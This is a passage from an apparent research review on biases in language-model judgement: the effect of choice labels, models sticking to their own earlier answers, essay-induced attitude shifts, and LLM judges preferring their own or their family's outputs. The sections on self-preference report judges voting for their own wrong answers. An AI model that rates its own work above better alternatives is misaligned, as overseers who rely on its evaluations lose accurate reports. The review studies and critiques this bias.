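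The calculation assumes that the label has the same effect on both options. If the label has less effect when it contradicts the evaluator's own preference, the mean still gives the average label effect, but S will include some of the difference. Scores near the ends of the scale cause a similar problem, since an explanation that already scores 4.5 has little room to rise. The evaluator also must not see the decision agent's reasons, because they would contradict a moved label.

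Chen and Risen used a different control in an experiment with 80 university students. The students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the two they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Some chose before the second ranking and others after it. Even among students who had not yet chosen, the print they would later pick tended to rise relative to the one they would reject. That movement can't have been a reaction to the choice, so it provides an estimate of how much existing preferences contribute.

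The equivalent for language models is to ask for interpretations of the traits without mentioning any decision, then sort the scores by what the decision agent picked. The gap between the scores for chosen and rejected options estimates S directly. This is easier with models than with people, because a researcher can start a new conversation with the same files and no memory of the previous test.

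Experiments on choice blindness also move the label, by secretly presenting people with an option they rejected as the one they picked. Johansson et al. (2013) used this method and found that choices can affect later preferences, which they discuss as a response to Chen and Risen's criticism. So the flaw in the older method does not mean that the effect is absent in people. Similarly, the selection confound in models leaves the size of the label effect unknown, but is no reason to assume that it is zero.

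The comparison between "was chosen" and "was chosen by you" largely escapes the objection. The evaluator's prior preference should be about the same under both wordings, because the candidates and the decisions come from the same procedure. Write L₁ for the effect of "was chosen" and L₂ for the effect of "was chosen by you". The increase in the gap is then

(L₂ + S) − (L₁ + S) = L₂ − L₁ = 5.8 − 3.9 = 1.9

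The preference cancels out, though it might not do so exactly if the two conditions happened to contain different candidates or if "by you" prompted the evaluator to rely more on its own tastes. Running both wordings on the same decisions would rule out the first possibility. For now, the 1.9-point increase is better evidence that wording affects the evaluation than the much larger 3.9-point gap is.

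### Why a choice label might change the interpretation

If models picked up the bias from human writing, as Zhuang and colleagues suggest, they may be reproducing how people defend their choices to reduce dissonance, without feeling any discomfort themselves. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) report a related pattern in *Kernels of Selfhood*. After GPT-4o wrote a positive or negative essay, its stated attitude shifted in a way that resembled human attempts to be consistent. The shift was much larger when the prompt gave the model an apparent choice of which essay to write. Lehr and colleagues caution that they don't know how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

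This account fits the effect of "by you" well. It fits the gap under "was chosen" less well, since a person has little reason to feel discomfort about somebody else's decision. It would fit that gap if the evaluator could see earlier in the conversation that it had made the decision itself, so the uncertainty about the set-up matters here too.

An effect of control can also arise in a system that hasn't learned from people's accounts of their decisions. *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, which Zhuang and colleagues cite as a reason for testing "by you", studied how language models and simpler agents trained by reinforcement learning learn from the results of their choices. The agents had an optimistic bias when they saw only the outcomes of the options they chose, and the bias disappeared when they had no control over the choice. Learning from rewards is a different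 task from interpreting a candidate's traits, so this is only an analogy.

The follow-up study proposes a simpler explanation. In the text that models learn from, praise usually accompanies chosen options. For example, a press release about a new chief executive explains why she was the right person, and a product review explains why the buyer is glad to have picked the product. A model could learn from such text to continue the word "chosen" with something favourable and "rejected" with something unfavourable. This link requires no notion of the model as the decision-maker, so it explains the gap under "was chosen" more easily than dissonance does. Explaining the increase under "by you" requires a further assumption, that people defend their own choices in writing more strongly than they praise other people's. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these models' training data.

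The follow-up study found that fine-tuning on examples that reassign the choice label at random nearly closed the gap in most of the models. We would expect this if a learned link were responsible. But the examples also train the models to give objective descriptions, so they might suppress the bias whatever its cause.

The evaluator may also misunderstand the task. If a manager says "We've chosen A. What does her preference for writing suggest?", a helpful colleague may assume that the manager wants reasons to feel confident about the decision, and may take a question about B as a request for reasons why B was rejected. A model that makes this assumption will describe A favourably and B unfavourably without necessarily judging A's trait to be better. Adding "by you" makes the request sound even more like "justify your decision", so this misunderstanding could explain both the original gap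 and the increase.

If the evaluator is answering the wrong question, a clearer prompt should largely solve the problem, but if it has learned to favour anything called "chosen", the bias may reappear even in tasks where the request is clear. The follow-up study found that several changes to the prompt sharply reduced the gap in most of the models. This only slightly favours the misunderstanding account, because an instruction can also lead a model to override a learned association.

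A more informative test would tell the evaluator that a coin toss picked A. An evaluator that was only trying to justify a decision should then treat the candidates alike, because there is no reasoning to defend, while one that responds to the word "chosen" should still favour A. Benney and Henkel found that people's memories did not favour an assigned option when they believed the assignment was random, and it would be useful to know whether the same is true of models. A second version could ask the evaluator to interpret each trait to help a panel decide whether to reopen the decision, since a one-sided defence would clearly be unhelpful for that purpose.

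These explanations are compatible, and different ones may fit different models. But a link between the word "chosen" and praise is unlikely to be the full explanation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* found that crediting an earlier answer to another model removed the bias, though in its task the model had to answer a factual question a second time instead of describing an option that had already been chosen.

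## Holding on to an earlier answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (July 2025), Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London tested whether models favour their own earlier choices. A model answered a factual question, then got a chance to keep or change its answer.

### The two-turn experiment

Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. In the first turn, the model read a question such as "What is the latitude of Ban Pa Sak?" with two options, 16.8 and 25.3, and answered a or b. The wrong option differed from the true latitude by 50%. The model answered correctly about three-quarters of the time.

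Before the model gave its final answer, the experimenters varied three things:

- its first answer either stayed in the conversation or gave way to "xx"
- a second language model agreed with it, disagreed with it, or had its own answer replaced by "xx"
- the prompt put the second model's accuracy at 50%, 60% and so on up to 100%

The experimenters invented the second model, so they could assign it any answer and any accuracy. The design has 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each.

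Comparing trials that show the model its earlier answer with trials that hide it controls for the selection confound, because the model already leans towards that answer in both cases. Any difference between the two conditions must come from what the model sees. Experiments with people lack this control, because researchers can't erase a person's memory of an answer she gave a minute ago.

### Confidence from token probabilities

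Kumaran and colleagues did not ask the model how sure it was. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a score for every possible next token before it writes one. After the words "My answer is:", the scores for "a" and "b" reveal which option the model leans towards and how strongly. If these scores are x_a and x_b, then

confidence in a = exp(x_a/τ) / (exp(x_a/τ) + exp(x_b/τ))

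where τ is a constant that makes the confidence less extreme as it increases. Suppose that the scores are 12 for a and 8 for b. With τ = 1, the confidence in a is 98%, but with τ = 3.3 it is 77%. The researchers used 3.3 for Gemma because, on 40,000 separate questions, this value brought confidence closest to the share of answers that were correct. The remaining mismatch averaged 9 percentage points.

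This method also records the model's initial confidence without adding it to the conversation. A person who has just said "I'm 77% sure", by contrast, may remember it and try to be consistent.

### What a visible answer changes

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Most of this difference comes from trials with opposing advice, in which it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer but changed an estimated 12% of hidden ones, because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt. This estimate is inferred from the averages, given that Gemma almost never changed a hidden answer when the advice agreed with it.

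Seeing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three other models showed a similar pattern:

| Model | Hidden minus visible, all trials | Changes after opposing advice: hidden / visible | Rise in confidence when visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% / 39.2% | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% / 39.2% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% / 83.8% | 0.14 |
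| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% / 36.2% | not available |

The researchers gave GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from OpenAI, a harder version of the task, in which the wrong option was only 6.25% from the true latitude. OpenAI did not provide o1-preview's token scores, and the researchers could afford to ask that model only 150 questions per condition. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, performed near chance on latitudes, so they gave it a different task. It changed its answer more often when the advice agreed with it (47.2%) than when it disagreed (33.7%), so the researchers did not analyse it further.

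Without advice, GPT-4o changed only 0.7% of its visible answers, against 35.2% of hidden ones. But when the second model disagreed, whether GPT-4o could see its own answer made little difference. Hiding the answer may also have had its own effect, because the model read in the prompt that its original answer "has been replaced by xx", which could sound like a hint that the answer was wrong. Without advice, hiding the answer left Gemma 3 12B's confidence almost unchanged but lowered GPT-4o's by about 0.15. Roughly half of GPT-4o's gap in confidence between visible and hidden answers without advice therefore comes from this drop, rather than from a rise when the answer is visible.

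### Too much weight on disagreement

The models kept their visible answers too readily when nobody objected, yet they overreacted to objections. Kumaran and colleagues measured this against Bayes' rule. If a model has confidence p in b, and a second model with accuracy q answers a, then its confidence in b should become

p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q)

Suppose that p is 0.80 and q is 0.70. The new confidence should be

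0.80 × 0.30 / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

If the second model answers a, Bayes' rule lowers the confidence in b by 0.17, and b is still the better answer. With hidden answers, opposing advice moved Gemma 3 12B's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule requires, on average. A fall that large would leave its confidence in b at about 0.37, so it would switch to a. The ratios for opposing advice were 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. If the second model had answered b instead, the correct confidence would be 0.90. Gemma 3 12B's average response to supportive advice was only 1.095 times the correct size, which would take its confidence to 0.91.

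The points at which Gemma changed its mind show the same overreaction. By the formula, a model should switch only when its confidence in its answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy, so the thresholds for advisers with accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% should be 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. Gemma's were 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than chance on a two-option question, its disagreement made Gemma switch more often than not if Gemma's confidence was below 0.77.

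The benchmark assumes that the two models make their mistakes independently. According to the prompt, the adviser had trained on the same dataset, so the models might well share some mistakes, but this would not justify the overreaction in the example. Suppose the models are right together 62% of the time, instead of the 56% that independence implies. When they disagree, the more accurate model is right with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, so its confidence should fall even less than it would if the mistakes were independent.

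Holding on to an earlier answer can partly offset a model's tendency to give objections too much weight. After opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B's confidence was on average 0.30 too low when its earlier answer was hidden, but 0.09 too high when that answer was visible. Removing a model's earlier answers from an evaluation could therefore make its judgements worse if it also receives objections that it overweights.

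### Copying and the pull of nearby text

A model might keep its answer because it copies the letter from the conversation without rereading the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials and its own correct answer in 8.8%, so it must have been processing the question.

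This means copying can't be the whole explanation, but it could still matter for latitudes, where the model is often unsure and has less reason to override the letter. Even in the easy task, the model kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, averaged over the kinds of advice.

A model might also give more weight to text in the conversation than to facts it learned in training. To test this, the researchers put 400 invented cities with four-letter names, along with their latitudes, in the prompt. With all the relevant facts in the conversation, the model still changed only 17.2% of visible answers, compared with 33.2% of hidden ones. The paper's main text reports no significant difference in size between this effect and the original one, but a figure caption describes the new effect as significantly lower.

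### Is it irrational to keep the answer?

A model's own earlier answer is weak evidence because it came from the same question and the same knowledge. It could still deserve some weight as a second assessment, since small changes in the prompt can lead the model to judge a question slightly differently.

The trials without advice suggest that Gemma gave its earlier answer too much weight. In these trials, Gemma kept its first answer whenever it could see it, so its final answers were exactly as accurate as its first ones, at about 75%. But its confidence rose by 0.21. Even if a rational model could infer something from its earlier answer, confidence that rises this much with no gain in accuracy is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

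However, token scores may reflect more than belief. After "My answer is b" in the first turn, the token "b" becomes more likely in the second turn partly because people usually repeat an answer they have given. The rise of 0.21 could include this effect as well as a stronger belief in b. The constant τ = 3.3 came from first answers, so it cannot correct for repetition.

The researchers then told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma now changed 31.3% of answers when they were hidden and 33.2% when they were visible, a difference that was not significant. This result would be surprising if Gemma had been using the visible answer as evidence, because another model's answer should be at least as informative as its own, since the other model may have information that Gemma lacks. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma has an irrational bias towards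 its own answers, which they attribute to a drive for self-consistency.

The comparison is flawed because the new prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt included no such statement about Gemma's own accuracy. Another model's answer can influence Gemma when the prompt gives that model's accuracy. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, supportive advice of this kind cut its rate of changing answers from about 12% to almost zero. The accuracy statement, rather than the answer's source, may therefore explain why the other model's first answer did not influence Gemma. The new prompt also gave Gemma the option to change "the original answer of LLM 1", which reads more like a request to correct another model's work than an offer to reconsider its own.

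A better test would state the same accuracy for both sources, such as 75%, and change only the name of the source. If Gemma still kept its own answers and not the other model's, ownership would be the likely cause. That wouldn't have to mean that Gemma has a drive to defend its answers. It could have learned the pattern from ordinary text, where a speaker who answers b tends to keep defending b, while a second speaker is free to disagree.

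### Essays written by choice and on demand

In the essay experiments mentioned earlier, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues tried to separate a commitment from the text that expresses it. They adapted induced compliance, a method from dissonance research in which people argue for a position they do not hold. Afterwards, their views often shift towards that position. The shift is usually larger, or only happens, when people believe they chose to make the argument.

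GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution, and then answered four questions about Putin on 7-point scales. GPT-4o was told that the questions were an unrelated task and that it should give its true perceptions based on its broad knowledge. In a first study with 150 runs, the ratings moved in the direction of the essay.

The second study had 900 runs, 150 in each of six conditions. In the choice condition, the prompt let GPT-4o "freely choose" which essay to write but added that one kind would be more useful. In the other condition, it demanded a particular essay. The preprint of January 2025 gives these average ratings of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall mean:

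| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two Putin essays was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one, so choice widened it by about a third, but most of the gap appeared even without a choice. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that this is unusual for people and suggest that part of the shift may be a "context window effect", in which favourable text earlier in the conversation makes favourable text more likely later. They argue that such an effect should not depend on whether the model chose the essay, so the increase with choice must have another source. To check whether the chosen essays were more persuasive, they had Claude 3.5 rate 600 essays for quality and positivity. Adjusting for those ratings barely reduced the effect of choice.

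Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, is 3.2 for the two Putin essays when GPT-4o had no choice and 4.2 when it had one. Lehr and colleagues note that human studies do not find effects this large. But 150 runs of one model with nearly the same prompt should vary less than 150 people, and a smaller spread makes d larger. These values therefore can't show that GPT-4o changed its ratings by more than people do.

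The study also compared an offer with a demand, so the prompts differed in tone as well as in whether they offered a choice. A polite request for one particular essay, with no mention of an alternative, would help separate the effect of tone from the effect of choice.

*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins, Elson and Hussey, 2025) repeated the first study three times. GPT-4o wrote the essay in some runs, and the user's message supplied it in others. The ratings followed the essay's slant in both cases. The results replicated the basic shift, but they undermine the idea that an essay affects the model's ratings only if the model wrote it.

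This does not explain why choice made the shift larger, because Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the second study. On that point, they argue more generally that everything a model does depends on the text in its context, and that small changes in wording can alter its output in ways people don't expect, so sensitivity to the word "choose" does not prove that a model has anything like a self. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient, and that new data invalidate the critics' evidence.

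### Why another model's choice might matter in one task and not another

The results so far seem to conflict. Gemma stopped favouring a visible answer when the prompt attributed it to another model. But Zhuang and colleagues found that evaluators interpreted a candidate's neutral traits more favourably when told only that the candidate "was chosen". If models favour only their own choices, a choice attributed to no one should have no effect.

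The phrase "was chosen" doesn't name a chooser, which may affect the evaluator's judgment. The evaluator could assume that a competent recruiter made the decision, or that it made the decision itself, rather than another model of unknown accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues did not test "chosen by another model", so none of their results directly contradicts Gemma's. The wider gap under "by you" fits an effect of ownership.

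The experiments also differ in how they handle the selection confound. Hiding the answer removes most of it for Gemma, but the neutral-trait gap still includes it. This is probably the most important difference, because it means the results may not conflict.

If the words "was chosen" do have an effect, the task could explain why. "Candidate A was chosen" implies that somebody approved of A, and an evaluator can easily interpret a neutral trait favourably. "My answer is b" gives no reason to believe b, and a question about latitude isn't open to generous interpretation. The essay results are consistent with this explanation, since a page of praise for Putin raised GPT-4o's ratings whoever had written it. Favourable content from any source may influence a model, but a bare answer may do so only when it is the model's own.

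The measures also differ in sensitivity. A Tendency Score can reflect a slightly warmer description, but a small rise in confidence need not change an answer. Gemma drew its answers at random according to its unscaled token probabilities, which are more extreme than the confidence figures. Under the formula above, a rise in confidence from 0.80 to 0.85 would reduce the chance of drawing the other option from 1.0% to 0.3%, which would be hard to see in the change rate. A rise from 0.55 to 0.60 would reduce it from 34% to 21%. The change rate could therefore miss small effects on easy questions but not on hard ones, and the roughly equal rates of 31.3% and 33.2% make a large overall effect unlikely.

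Swapping the labels between the two tasks would test these explanations. Evaluators could interpret the neutral traits of candidates labelled "chosen by another language model", with an unlabelled version as the baseline. Gemma could see an earlier answer about latitude without being told who gave it. If Gemma kept that answer as often as its own, the missing attribution would explain much of the apparent conflict. If Gemma treated it like another model's answer, and evaluators still favoured candidates chosen by another model, the difference would have to come from the tasks or the models.

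## Unlabelled comparisons of a judge's own work with others'

In the experiments described so far, the evaluator saw an earlier choice or read about one. In blind evaluation it does neither, so a judge comparing its own answer with another model's isn't told which is its own. It may still favour its own answer, and researchers have proposed two explanations.

### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that a judge prefers its own text because it recognises it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person. They asked the model which summary was better and, in a separate prompt, which one it had written.

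GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. The models also favoured their own work. When any two of them compared their summaries, the scores they gave their own added up to more than 1. Suppose GPT-4 gives its summary a 70% chance of being better than Llama 2's, and Llama 2 gives its own a 50% chance. The total is 1.2, but it would be 1 if the models agreed. A difference in quality can't explain the extra 0.2, because both models compared the same two texts. But it might arise because the models have different standards and each writes the kind of summary it rates highly.

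Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. With 500 training examples, accuracy rose above 90%, and the trained models that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. The training also made the models more confident in their pairwise answers, which could have moved both scores together.

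A model asked which text it wrote may also pick whichever seems better. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found signs of this in tests of up to 21 models. Models recognised their own text almost perfectly when the alternative came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. Most did slightly better than chance against models of equal strength, so they probably can recognise their own text to some extent. Training models to recognise their own text could also make them favour it as judges on AlpacaEval, a common test of instruction following. This is better evidence that recognition can cause a preference, but it doesn't show that recognition explains the preferences of models without that training.

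Recognition is much weaker when a model sees only one text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most of the ten models tested rarely claimed any text as their own, and their guesses about which of the ten had written a text were close to random.

The alternative explanation is familiarity. A judge may favour text that it finds easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it,

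perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the text's perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. A model usually gives the tokens in its own text higher probabilities than those in other models' text, so its own text has lower perplexity.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used conversations in which people had already compared two models' responses. Most of the open models it studied favoured low-perplexity responses, several more strongly than people did. The pattern was similar whether or not the judge had written one of the responses, which suggests that familiarity with the text matters more than authorship.

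GPT-4 showed the largest self-preference of the judges Wataoka and colleagues tested, but they could not obtain its perplexities. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of cases when they preferred its response, but in only 42.5% when they preferred the other one. The difference, 0.520, was the paper's measure of bias. In one of the disagreements, a user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's response, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

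### When a judge is right to prefer its own work

The figure of 0.520 may overstate GPT-4's bias. People preferred its response in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, so its response was usually the better one. Any judge that could tell which response was better would often prefer GPT-4's, including in some of the 278 cases where people didn't. Some of those cases were probably close, and another person might have voted differently.

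Questions with a known answer make it easier to separate bias from good judgement. Suppose that a strong model and a weak one answer many questions, and that exactly one of them is right on 100 of these. The strong model is right on 80. It then judges all 100 pairs, and votes for its own answer on 78 of the 80 questions it got right and on 12 of the 20 it got wrong. It has preferred itself 90% of the time, but a perfect judge would have preferred it 80% of the time. Two further figures describe the same votes:

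- of its 90 votes for itself, 78 were correct, or 87%
- of the 20 questions it got wrong, it voted for itself on 12, or 60%

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls the first figure the legitimate self-preference ratio and the second the harmful self-preference propensity. It measures both for 11 judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models on mathematics problems (MATH500), factual multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+), and saw every pair in both orders.

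Models that did better on a task also preferred their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. They were also more accurate judges, so much of this preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on MATH500 and only one of the two answers was right, its own was right 96.57% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU.

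Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are more biased in favour of the mistakes they do make. The model's overall rate of preferring itself was 55%, but that includes questions that both models answered correctly, where a fair judge should often declare a tie. It is therefore misleading to contrast that rate with the much higher 86%, as they do.

A wrong vote isn't necessarily favouritism either. If a judge has worked out that the answer to a problem is 12, and the correct answer is 15, it will probably vote for any solution that ends in 12. The same error causes both the wrong answer and the wrong vote. Strong models might be especially prone to this, because the few problems they fail tend to be hard ones.

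### Replacing the judge's wrong answer

To find out how much of the harmful preference depends on authorship, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer stayed the same. If J is the judge and s is the probability that it votes for a wrong answer, the excess is

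s(J's own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer)

Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answer a 40% chance of being better than the correct one, and gives other models' wrong answers a 36% chance on average. The judge makes many mistakes, but only 4 of the 40 percentage points can come from a preference for its own work.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to 37,448 pairs, repeating the methods of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. On tasks without an answer key, other language models decided which response was worse. A few results show how much the excess varied:

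| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Larger models still tended to show more self-preference than smaller ones, but the estimates for the strongest models are based on few mistakes. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's result on MATH500 comes from only 20 wrong answers.

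Chae and colleagues cite Roytburg and colleagues as attributing roughly 90% of measured self-preference to evaluator uncertainty, meaning the judge's difficulty in assessing hard questions. The paper's introduction gives 89.6%, but its abstract uses the same number for the results that stayed significant, which would mean almost the opposite. The detailed results support the introduction. They list the percentage by which the control reduced the original figure for each judge and dataset. These reductions average about 89.6% across the 50 results that don't involve news summaries, and about 93.5% with the four news results included.

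The average reduction of 90% doesn't measure how much of a known bias disappeared, because the original figures include ordinary mistakes. A judge that guessed at random would vote for its own wrong answers half the time without favouring them. The average also gives a result from 20 wrong answers as much weight as one from more than 2,000. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge was more likely to vote for other models' wrong answers than for its own, and in the average these partly cancel the cases where a large excess remained.

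The control may also remove more than uncertainty, because it removes anything that makes the judge treat two wrong answers alike, including a confident mistake that both answers share. In a check on mathematics, facts and programming, Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Qwen2.5-72B's average excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, but Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. The judge's agreement with the final answer therefore doesn't explain all of the remaining preference.

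The control works less well for summaries because their quality varies by degree. GPT-4's summary and its replacement both had to be worse than a third summary, but one could still be much better than the other. The replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, so GPT-4's negative excess may only mean that those models wrote better summaries.

Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned step by step before voting. Reasoning can reduce mistakes of every kind, so without the control this result does not show that the judges became less partial to their own work. When Roytburg and colleagues added reasoning to their test, Qwen2.5-14B's excess on MATH500 was 18.4 points, up from −2.8 without reasoning.

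### Comparing judges on the same text

Another way to control for quality is to check whether a judge scores a text higher than other judges do. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. No judge scored its own text, so the experiment measured favouritism towards other models in the judge's family.

How much more support a judge gives its own family than it gives the others can reflect the quality of the answers rather than bias. Across the four families in the experiment, this gap correlated almost perfectly with answer quality (r = 0.95). Qwen, which wrote the best answers, looked strongly biased, with a gap of 16 points, while Yi, which wrote the worst, looked unbiased.

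Awuni and colleagues instead compared how much different judges supported the same family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average support of 0.620, where 0.5 means no preference, while the other judges gave them 0.544. For Yi's answers, the figures were 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others. Both judges favoured their own family's answers by 7.6 points. Yi's bias had been hidden because it only raised support for weak answers to about even. Judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by amounts ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

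The same data offer some support for the familiarity explanation. The judges' average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from their own family and −1.38 for other text (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the favouritism. Text from a judge's own family is usually more predictable, so predictability could stand in for something else that models in a family share, such as similar standards for a good answer.

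Other results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, judges' preferences were only weakly correlated with differences in perplexity (about −0.3 to −0.4). *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that some self-preference remained even among the most predictable outputs. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that five models were more certain about the next token when reading their own text than when reading any other model's, but this greater certainty need not lead them to give their own text a higher score.

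### Judging selections instead of writing

In all these experiments, the judge's own work differed from the alternatives in wording, style and content. Chae and colleagues removed differences in wording by having models select text instead of writing it. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the same pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for writing a single story, and did this 30 times, giving 300 selections in total. The experiment did not include writing the stories.

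The selections still differed by model. Two random selections of 20 would share two constraints on average. Two of GPT-5.5's selections typically shared 11 or 12, while two of Mistral Large 3's shared about three. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the other 299 correctly identified which model had made it 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Every model then rated all 300 selections three times, without knowing where they came from. It gave each selection a score from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how much the constraints depended on one another, and whether they promised a story worth telling. The average scores were:

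| Judge | Own selections | Others' selections | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.88 | 3.79 | +1.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.78 | 4.92 | +0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.86 | 4.34 | +0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.01 | 3.50 | +0.51 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.73 | 4.49 | +0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.41 | 4.21 | +0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.51 | 5.47 | +0.04 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.94 | 6.02 | −0.08 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.68 | 4.35 | −0.67 |
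| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.75 | 4.65 | −0.90 |

Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rated their own selections significantly higher than others', while Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated theirs significantly lower. The quality of the selections seems to explain much of this. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own selections by the largest margin, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best.

To separate quality from self-preference, Chae and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which estimates several influences on a score at once:

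score = β₀ + β_S × self + judge + selector + selection + error

Here β₀ is the overall average, and "self" is 1 when a judge rates its own selection and 0 otherwise. The judge term accounts for strict and generous judges, the selector term for models that generally select well or badly, and the selection term for differences between individual selections. β_S is how many extra points judges give their own selections after these adjustments.

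In an invented example, the overall average score is 4.5, a judge scores 0.5 points lower than most, and its selections are 0.8 points better than average. The predicted score for its own selections is then 4.8. If the judge gives them 5.0, the extra 0.2 points count as self-preference.

With all ten judges, β_S was +0.181 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.23). Chae and colleagues then excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, because each put at least 81% of its ratings on two neighbouring scores in every category. The coefficient fell to +0.003 (interval −0.05 to 0.06).

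### Whether the exclusion is justified

These two judges raised the estimate, although neither gave its own selections noticeably higher scores than others'. The likely reason is that the statistical model treats every judge as equally sensitive to differences in quality. Suppose that other judges rate a model's selections one point below average, but the model itself gives almost everything a 6. The formula predicts a 5 for its own selections, so the 6 counts as a point of self-preference even though the judge has treated all the selections alike.

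That is a good reason to distrust the two judges' contribution to +0.181. But judges vary by degree in how well they tell selections apart, and the 81% figure appears to describe these two judges rather than a cutoff set in advance. A statistical model that allowed for a different spread of scores for each judge would deal with the problem without excluding any judges.

Chae and colleagues checked the result in another way. They kept all ten judges but added a random slope, which lets each judge have its own degree of self-preference instead of assuming that all ten share one. The average effect was still +0.181, but its confidence interval widened to between −0.08 and +0.44, so it was no longer significant. The estimated standard deviation between judges was 0.41. With ten judges, that alone gives the average a standard error of about

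0.41 / √10 ≈ 0.13

The original interval was much narrower because the analysis treated thousands of ratings as evidence about one shared effect. More ratings from the same ten judges can't show much about how other judges would behave.

The check supports the conclusion that these judges have no consistent preference for their own selections, but not that the average effect is almost exactly zero, because that figure appears only after the exclusion. The data are still compatible with an average preference of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The narrow interval around +0.003 has the same weakness as the original interval, because it assumes that the remaining eight judges share a single effect.

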